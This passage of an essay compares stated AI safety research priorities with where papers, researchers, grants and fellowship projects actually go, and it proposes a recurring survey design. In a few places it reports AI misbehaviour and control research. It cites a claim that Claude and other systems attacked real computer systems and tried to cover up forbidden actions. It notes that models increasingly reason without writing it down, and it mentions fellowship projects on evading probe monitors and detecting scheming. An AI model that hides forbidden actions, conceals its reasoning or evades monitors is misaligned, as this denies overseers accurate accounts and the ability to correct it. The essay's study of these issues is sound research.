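The sampling frame would be everyone who, in the past two years, had published safety research (including on forums), worked on a company's safety team, held a safety grant or mentored in a fellowship. The organisers would invite 600 of these people at random, with a set number from each agenda and type of employer, and publish the response rate for each group.

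In its 2023 pilot, AI Impacts found that offering $50 raised the response rate substantially. Senior safety researchers may need more, so this survey would pay $150 for 20 minutes. If 40% answered, paying those 240 people would cost $36,000. The organisers would then offer $500 each to 40 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer three quick questions, to see whether their views differed from those of respondents. The total would be at most $56,000, or about 0.6% of the $10 million in spending the survey was meant to guide.

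**Overlapping assignments.** The list would have 36 agendas, each with roughly the same number of researchers working on it, so that no field gained from having more entries. Each respondent would judge six well-known agendas shared by all respondents, six from their own or neighbouring fields, and six chosen at random. The other 30 agendas would average about 96 judges each, compared with about five per area in the 2025 specialist survey. To measure how the list's divisions affect the answers, the organisers could show a random half of respondents a version that divided interpretability more finely.

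**Best-worst choices.** Respondents would see four agendas at a time and pick the best and the worst. Suppose Mara, the invented researcher, sees control, evaluations, interpretability and theory, and picks control as best and theory as worst. Her two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only evaluations against interpretability. Nine such sets would show her each of her 18 agendas twice. An agenda's score would be:

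score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

An agenda that respondents saw 200 times, and chose as best 80 times and worst 30 times, would score (80 − 30) / 200 = 0.25. A respondent could not raise every agenda's score by being generous. Because the scores would only compare agendas with each other, the survey would include a separate question on whether total spending on safety research should grow.

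The survey would define "best" as the best use of $10 million over two years, on top of existing funding. A random half of respondents would instead consider $100 million over five years, to test whether areas such as hardware security rank higher when more time and money are available. Respondents would also divide their budget among the six common agendas, to show how strongly they prefer some agendas to others.

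Running the survey twice a year should be manageable, since LEAP surveys its panel every month. Each round would include agendas suggested by respondents in the previous one, and the organisers would publish the results within a month. Two thirds of the people invited would be previous respondents and one third would be new. If control fell from third place to tenth among people who had answered both times, researchers would have changed their minds, whereas a fall only among the newcomers would more likely reflect a change in who was answering.

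## Where research effort goes, and whether it follows stated priorities

Survey respondents can rate every agenda highly, but researchers have limited time and must choose what to work on. Counting papers, people, grants and projects therefore gives some check on whether the field acts on its stated priorities. The counts are patchy, but they suggest that evaluations get plenty of attention and theory gets little, as the specialists' ratings would imply. The clearest mismatch is within interpretability, where researchers have published most on the kind of work that specialists rated lowest.

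### Papers

In 2023, about 3.3% of AI publications were on AI safety, broadly defined. This figure shows how small the field is but doesn't measure how its researchers divide their effort.

An older study looked at that division inside companies. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on three approaches, and expected companies to have little incentive to take them up:

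- safety in systems of several interacting AIs
- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave so that they can study them
- safety by design, meaning systems whose structure makes them safe

A few months later, O'Brien and colleagues surveyed specialists, who ranked all six multi-agent areas between 7th and 18th. So the companies had mostly not worked on a subject that specialists thought promising. The specialists ranked simplified models for studying misalignment 22nd and disagreed sharply about verifiable architectures.

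The 2025 shallow review of technical safety research gives newer counts. Its section *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 202 papers under 14 topics, from sparse coding (44 papers) to pragmatic interpretability (three). Some of these topics are close enough to areas in the specialist survey to allow a comparison.

| Area in the specialist survey | Rank of 76 | Closest topics in the review | Papers | Share of the 202 |
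|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying methods | 13th | Pragmatic interpretability, monitoring concepts, lie and deception detectors | 25 | 12% |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39th | Extracting latent knowledge | 9 | 4% |
| Developmental interpretability | 50th | Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | 14 | 7% |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60th | Sparse coding, reverse engineering | 77 | 38% |

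The lowest-ranked area has about three times as many papers as the highest-ranked one. The matching is loose, and the review itself warns that the section "isn't very conceptually clean". For example, some of the lie detectors it includes don't use the model's internals. But adding steering methods and the comparison of models before and after fine-tuning to the top row would only raise that row to 49 papers, or 24%.

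Timing explains part of the mismatch. The specialists answered the survey between December 2024 and March 2025, and researchers had probably begun many of these papers before then.

Paper counts also give a workshop note the same weight as the result of two years' work. They miss research that companies don't publish, and they favour agendas whose results divide easily into papers. A team that spends a year building a monitoring system for one company's agents, for example, may publish nothing.

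### People

There were an estimated 1,250 AI safety researchers worldwide in 2025, compared with more than 17,000 staff at the frontier AI companies. Dividing the 1,250 among agendas is easiest for theory, because most of its organised teams are small and separate:

- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is trying to define mathematically what counts as an explanation of a neural network, has six to ten researchers.
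- CORAL, which develops a mathematical theory of how agents learn, has two or three full-time researchers.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley has roughly eight to twelve people working on systems that are uncertain about what humans want and learn it by interacting with them.

That makes 16 to 25 people, or 1% to 2% of the total. Two larger efforts could also count as theory. LawZero, a non-profit led by Yoshua Bengio, has about 15 researchers working on an AI that makes predictions but does not act. The British government's Safeguarded AI programme funds about 50 mathematicians and software engineers. Including both would bring theory to about 7% of the total.

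The tally depends on where the line between theory and engineering is drawn. The Safeguarded AI team, for example, gave up building a prototype in November 2025 and turned to making verification tools that AI companies could use, which is closer to engineering. The tally also leaves out theorists who work alone or in university departments, so the true share of theorists could be higher.

Headcounts for interpretability and control are harder to produce because one person can belong to both. For example, someone who reads a model's internal activity to catch it misbehaving is doing both.

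Adding up the intakes of several fellowship programmes also overstates the number of newcomers, because some people are counted more than once. Of the 647 former fellows in the data set behind *Where do AI safety fellows go*, 139 (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship, as had 45 of the 218 from MATS. The overstatement is largest for agendas whose researchers do several fellowships before finding a job.

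### Money

The funding platform Manifund runs Trace, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources. Trace labels grants by cause, but judging by the labels, any total by agenda would be uncertain.

Manifund's page *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* shows how grants to one organisation can be filed under different categories. The centre places reporters in newsrooms to cover AI, and has received 17 grants worth $26.0 million since 2022. Trace files an $807,000 grant from September 2026 under "training pipelines" and several small ones from June under "advocacy". Both labels are reasonable, since the centre trains journalists and their articles may influence policy, but a total of the advocacy grants would omit the $807,000.

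Research grants are also hard to assign to a single agenda. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Redwood is best known for its work on control, but it also investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents, presumably with some of that money. Counting the whole grant as control funding would therefore probably overstate how much goes to control.

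Grants this large can make up most of an agenda's total funding. The $36 million is more than three times the $10 million that O'Brien and colleagues asked the specialists they surveyed to imagine spending on each area.

The biggest omission from grant databases is what companies spend on their own safety teams. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both employ interpretability groups whose salaries and computing costs don't appear as grants. A database could therefore show interpretability receiving less philanthropic money than control even if total spending on interpretability is much higher.

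Funders' calls for proposals show what research they want to fund, which is not always what they end up funding. In Open Philanthropy's (2025) guide to research areas for its 2025 call, at least seven areas involve looking inside models or making them easier to look inside, including activation monitoring, interpretability benchmarks and more transparent architectures. The guide also lists control evaluations and tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviours. Fewer of the areas are theoretical, such as the study of which solutions training tends to favour and work on "conceptual clarity" about the risks.

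The number of entries is again a poor guide to how much money each area receives. A funder could list seven kinds of interpretability research and give most of its money to one group working on AI control.

### Training projects

Fellowship projects are a useful measure because they show what senior researchers want newcomers to learn. For the December 2026 analysis, Garg used the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each project or mentor stream with research themes.

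This method can misstate each agenda's share of research effort in two ways. It counts a mentor stream and a project equally, even if the stream takes six fellows and the project takes two. It also counts everything mentors offered, including projects that attracted no suitable applicants.

SPAR, a part-time online programme, listed 137 projects for its spring round and gave many of them several labels (SPAR, 2026). Among the first 53 projects on the list, the most common labels are international governance (12 projects), alignment (11) and AI security (10). The "alignment" label covers work ranging from training methods that discourage reward hacking to a benchmark of how well models infer what users want.

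Of the agendas this report follows, evaluations, interpretability and control together account for only 16 of the 53 projects. Eight projects have an evaluation label, seven an interpretability label and seven a control label, and some have more than one. One project is labelled scalable oversight, and none has a label for theory.

Five of the seven control projects are also labelled as interpretability or evaluations. One of these tests how well models can evade monitoring by probes, which are simple tools that read a model's internal activity. Another, which looks inside models for early signs of scheming, is labelled as control, interpretability and evaluations.

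Some labels are also odd. For example, a project on running models with whole-number arithmetic, so that outsiders can check their results, is labelled "developmental interpretability", though a reader of its description would probably file it under security.

### Stated rank beside share of effort

The table compares the specialists' ratings from early 2025 with the 53 SPAR projects from spring 2026. The last column divides each project equally among its labels, so a project with three labels counts as one third under each.

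| Agenda | Mean promise score | Stated rank | Projects, of 53 | Share | Share after dividing projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 17.8 | 1 | 8 | 15% | 8% |
| Control | 17.0 | 2 | 7 | 13% | 5% |
| Interpretability | 13.5 | 3 | 7 | 13% | 8% |
| Theory | 10.7 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Several choices went into the matching, and some of them change the order:

- **Scores.** Each agenda's score is the plain average of its areas' promise scores: eight areas for evaluations, seven for interpretability, six for safety theory and one for control.
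- **Control.** The score covers only control of untrusted models. Adding the monitoring of agents would raise it to 18.4 and put control first. Adding SPAR's other two projects on models' written reasoning would give control nine projects, the most of any agenda here.
- **Evaluations.** The count includes SPAR's separate label for behavioural evaluation. Without it, there would be five projects.
- **Interpretability.** The score leaves out two related areas from other categories. With them it would be 14.2, still third.
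- **Theory.** The score leaves out the mathematics of deep learning, which would lower it to 9.1. The project count leaves out three projects labelled "philosophy of AI". Counting them as conceptual research would give theory 6%.
- **Scalable oversight.** It is not in the table, but would have a score of 11.8 and one project.

Theory comes last in both rankings under all of these choices, and its small headcount is consistent with that. The agreement is informative because theory is neglected, and extra money usually achieves more in neglected areas. Specialists still thought the next $10 million would achieve relatively little if spent on theory research.

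Interpretability does better in the projects than in the ratings. It equals control when a project counts fully under each of its labels, and gets about one and a half times control's share when each project is split among its labels. But that difference comes from a handful of projects, and one programme for relatively inexperienced researchers can't represent the whole field.

The data on control support few conclusions, because only four specialists rated it and researchers and funders often disagree about whether a given project belongs to it. Multi-agent research is another likely gap. It was rated highly, but it accounts for three of the 53 projects (6%) and no company papers up to 2024.

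### Why a gap need not be a mistake

Suppose a field has three agendas and $60 million to spend in blocks of $10 million. The table shows the hypothetical benefit of each successive block. Returns fall because researchers do the most useful projects first.

| Agenda | First $10m | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 50 | 30 | 18 | 8 |
| Control | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
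| Theory | 16 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The best plan is to buy the six most valuable blocks, which gives interpretability $30 million, control $20 million and theory $10 million, for a total benefit of 174.

If the field's researchers were asked where the next $10 million should go, they would rank interpretability last, because the money would produce a benefit of 8 there, compared with 10 in control and 9 in theory. Interpretability still rightly has half the budget, and moving $10 million from it to control would give up a benefit of 18 to gain 10. A critic who compared the ranking with the budget might wrongly conclude that the field was ignoring its experts.

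Suppose instead that interpretability had received $40 million because it was fashionable, and control and theory $10 million each. The total benefit would be 162. The next block would be worth 20 in control, 9 in theory and less than 8 in interpretability, so the researchers would give the same ranking as before. This time the critic would be right, because moving $10 million from interpretability to control would lose 8 and gain 20.

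Ranking the options for the next $10 million therefore can't distinguish a well-run field from a badly run one, but the size of the differences between the options can. In the well-run field, the three options are nearly equal, while in the badly run one, control is more than twice as good as any other option.

Existing surveys are little help in estimating those sizes. A promise score of 17.0 for control and 13.5 for interpretability doesn't mean that money achieves 26% more in control, because the scores are based on how strongly respondents agreed with statements. They also only partly reflect the value of extra spending, since the importance statement was about solving an area's core problems.

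Feature and circuit analysis had the most papers but ranked 60th, and two explanations fit this mismatch. The area may have deserved that much work, then ranked low because researchers had already done the best projects. Or it may have had too many researchers all along.

Interpretability researchers' later actions are better evidence of their priorities than the ranking, because a lab that moves existing staff is changing its current budget, not just saying where the next dollar should go. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team pivoted over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. The team now chooses problems where it has an advantage over other teams and checks its progress with experiments.

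Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Its main aim used to be to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

So both teams moved towards the applied work that specialists had ranked 13th. The earlier allocation may still have been right at the time, because circumstances changed too. Lindsey notes that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity are therefore more useful now than they would have been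 when models wrote down nearly all their reasoning.

### Other reasons for a gap

Newcomers' skills depend on which courses are available. ARENA, a month-long bootcamp whose material many fellowship mentors expect applicants to know, covers deep learning, transformers (the design behind language models) and mechanistic interpretability. Its graduates can start an interpretability project right away but might need months of reading before they could contribute to decision theory.

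Mentors decide which projects exist. Of SPAR's 53 projects, one mentor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offers three of the five on governing computing power, and one at the American Enterprise Institute offers three of the five on biosecurity. If these two mentors had been unavailable that spring, each subject would have lost more than half its projects, even if no one's priorities had changed.

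This seems to be one of the strongest explanations for gaps in training projects. A programme could test it fairly easily by asking its mentors which projects they would most like to see and comparing their answers with the projects they offer.

Selective fellowships look for published work. Anecdotally, the typical person accepted to a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference, or something equivalent. A young researcher who needs a paper within a year has good reason to choose a benchmark or an analysis of features over a theory that may take five years to produce results.

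The need to publish may explain why researchers kept writing so many papers on features after specialists had become less enthusiastic about that research. But it can't explain theory's low ratings, because the specialists who rated theory didn't have to publish in it, and AE Studio's respondents accurately predicted that their colleagues would rank it last.

**Access to models.** Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal activity, and outsiders can get these only for open-weight models. Research on those models is therefore easy to start. Outside researchers who want to test control methods on the most capable systems depend on the access companies provide.

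Grants of computing time may strengthen this effect. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. Matching the $10 million in the specialist survey would take 200 grants of that size, but a graduate student could choose a thesis topic because of just one.

Thinking Machines had recently released open-weight models, and the credits are for its own product, Tinker. The company's list of suggested topics begins with making models safer to release openly, such as by improving their ability to defend computer systems without equally improving their ability to attack them. This research is useful and also serves the company's strategy. Another heading on the list, measuring and forecasting risk, is close to the area that the specialists ranked first.

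Companies also direct research toward their own emergencies. Lindsey says that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, among other unwanted behaviour, and that the causes now need to be investigated and explained to the public. Anthropic's team has put significant effort into this. Commercial pressure and safety priorities align here, since customers and regulators want to know why a model broke into someone's system. They align less on multi-agent safety, where harm could come from interactions between several companies' products and no single company would be clearly to blame.

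A few donors provide much of the field's money. Coefficient Giving, for example, accounts for 89% of the Tarbell Center's funding. When an organisation depends this heavily on one funder, the opinions of the funder's staff can matter more to it than the average opinion of 53 specialists.

Those opinions vary. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy stressed the risk that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* goes further and calls for technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. A funder with that aim might reject an excellent test for today's models and support a theoretical project that most specialists would rate poorly.

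In 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited founders to launch safety initiatives on critical problems that "no one owns". A funder that looks for neglected problems will deliberately depart from the field's current allocation of effort, which could correct the field's mistakes or cause new ones.

The total amount of funding could affect where research effort goes more than any funder's preferences do. Stan reported in September that another $40 billion a year depended on two AI companies going public. Chen (2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*) writes that one of them, Anthropic, had done so by late November. Chen also asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that some of the main safety donors have much of their wealth in AI.

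In the invented example above, a larger budget would soon use up the best remaining projects in control and theory. The next-dollar ranking could then change several times a year, but surveys of specialists come out every few years.

### Ambition, and the number of people in interpretability

In May 2026 Braun started a discussion about whether the field rewards the right kind of risk. Braun complained that jobs and funding favoured unambitious research, and praised people who had pursued ambitious directions that had not worked out, or had not yet. Braun included projects that many others could have seen at the time were unlikely to succeed, as long as they were unlikely to do active harm.

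Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that he would rather praise ambitious directions he was glad people had tried, given what they knew at the start, such as ARC's work. Otherwise, he could not think of ambitious directions he wished had stronger incentives.

They differ partly over expected value. A project with a 5% chance of producing 1,000 units of benefit is worth 50 on average, so it beats a safe project worth 20 even though it will probably fail. With a 1% chance, it is worth only 10. Praising both risky projects would encourage people to take the bad bet as well as the good one, but Braun worries that praising neither would leave only the safe project.

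Shlegeris has the stronger argument about funding, because a funder has to separate the two bets. But praise is easy to give, and if jobs and grants already discourage risk, some indiscriminate encouragement may do more good than harm.

His main counterexample was mechanistic interpretability. He thought the field's ambitious mood had made its research worse, and that its researchers could have done better work on something else. The second claim is hard to check, but a calculation shows what it depends on.

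Suppose interpretability attracted 100 researchers who each produced one unit of safety benefit, and each would have produced 1.5 units in another safety agenda. If all 100 would otherwise have joined that agenda, the field would have lost 50 units through their choice of interpretability. If only 40 would have joined it and the other 60 would have left safety research altogether, the alternative would have produced 60 units, so the field would have gained 40. The two outcomes are equal if about 67 of the researchers would have joined the other agenda.

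So his claim holds only if most interpretability researchers would have worked on safety anyway, or if the alternatives were far more valuable. Interpretability has a scientific appeal that control may lack, and it probably attracted some people who would otherwise have studied something unrelated to safety, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Fellowship programmes could ask their former interpretability fellows what they would have done instead, though such guesses are unreliable.

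Anthropic's team now uses its experience to monitor models and investigate misbehaviour. This also counts against his view, because years of ambitious research may have trained people for practical safety work. But a team that had started with practical problems might have reached the same point sooner, which is roughly what he wished had happened.

Interpretability researchers take the issue seriously too. Barez and colleagues list opportunity cost among the field's risks for AI safety, along with false confidence from partial understanding and methods that fail once a system is in use.

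### Is top-rated evaluation work short of money?

O'Brien and colleagues described highly rated work such as evaluations as undercapitalised, but they didn't measure spending. The specialists they surveyed agreed that another $10 million would bring significant advances, which could be true however much funding an area already had.

The same reasoning would apply to most of the list, because the average tractability rating across the ranked areas was above neutral.

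An area should be called undercapitalised when good projects can't start for lack of funding. Suppose funders receive 40 proposals for evaluations and judge 15 of them good. If they can afford only six of the 15, the area is short of money. But if they fund all 15, more money would mostly go to weaker projects, and the area needs more people with good ideas.

Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, described something closer to the second case. A shortage of staff to assess grants had limited the organisation's spending for a year or two. But when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to start. He was writing about technical safety research as a whole, so evaluations could have been an exception, and what counts as excellent depends on the grantmaker's own standards.

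The later evidence doesn't suggest severe neglect. Evaluations had at least as many SPAR projects as interpretability or control. In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy asked for tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviours, which closely matches the latent-capabilities area that 16 specialists had rated highly. Attendees of the February 2026 summit mostly thought the field was short of talented people, not money.

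Some areas could still be underfunded. Evaluations of chemical and biological dangers may need secure laboratories and specialists who can earn more elsewhere, so a few small grants could fall far short of what they need. A fair test would combine spending on each area with funders' records of good proposals they rejected. Trace covers part of the spending, but the rejected proposals are mostly private.
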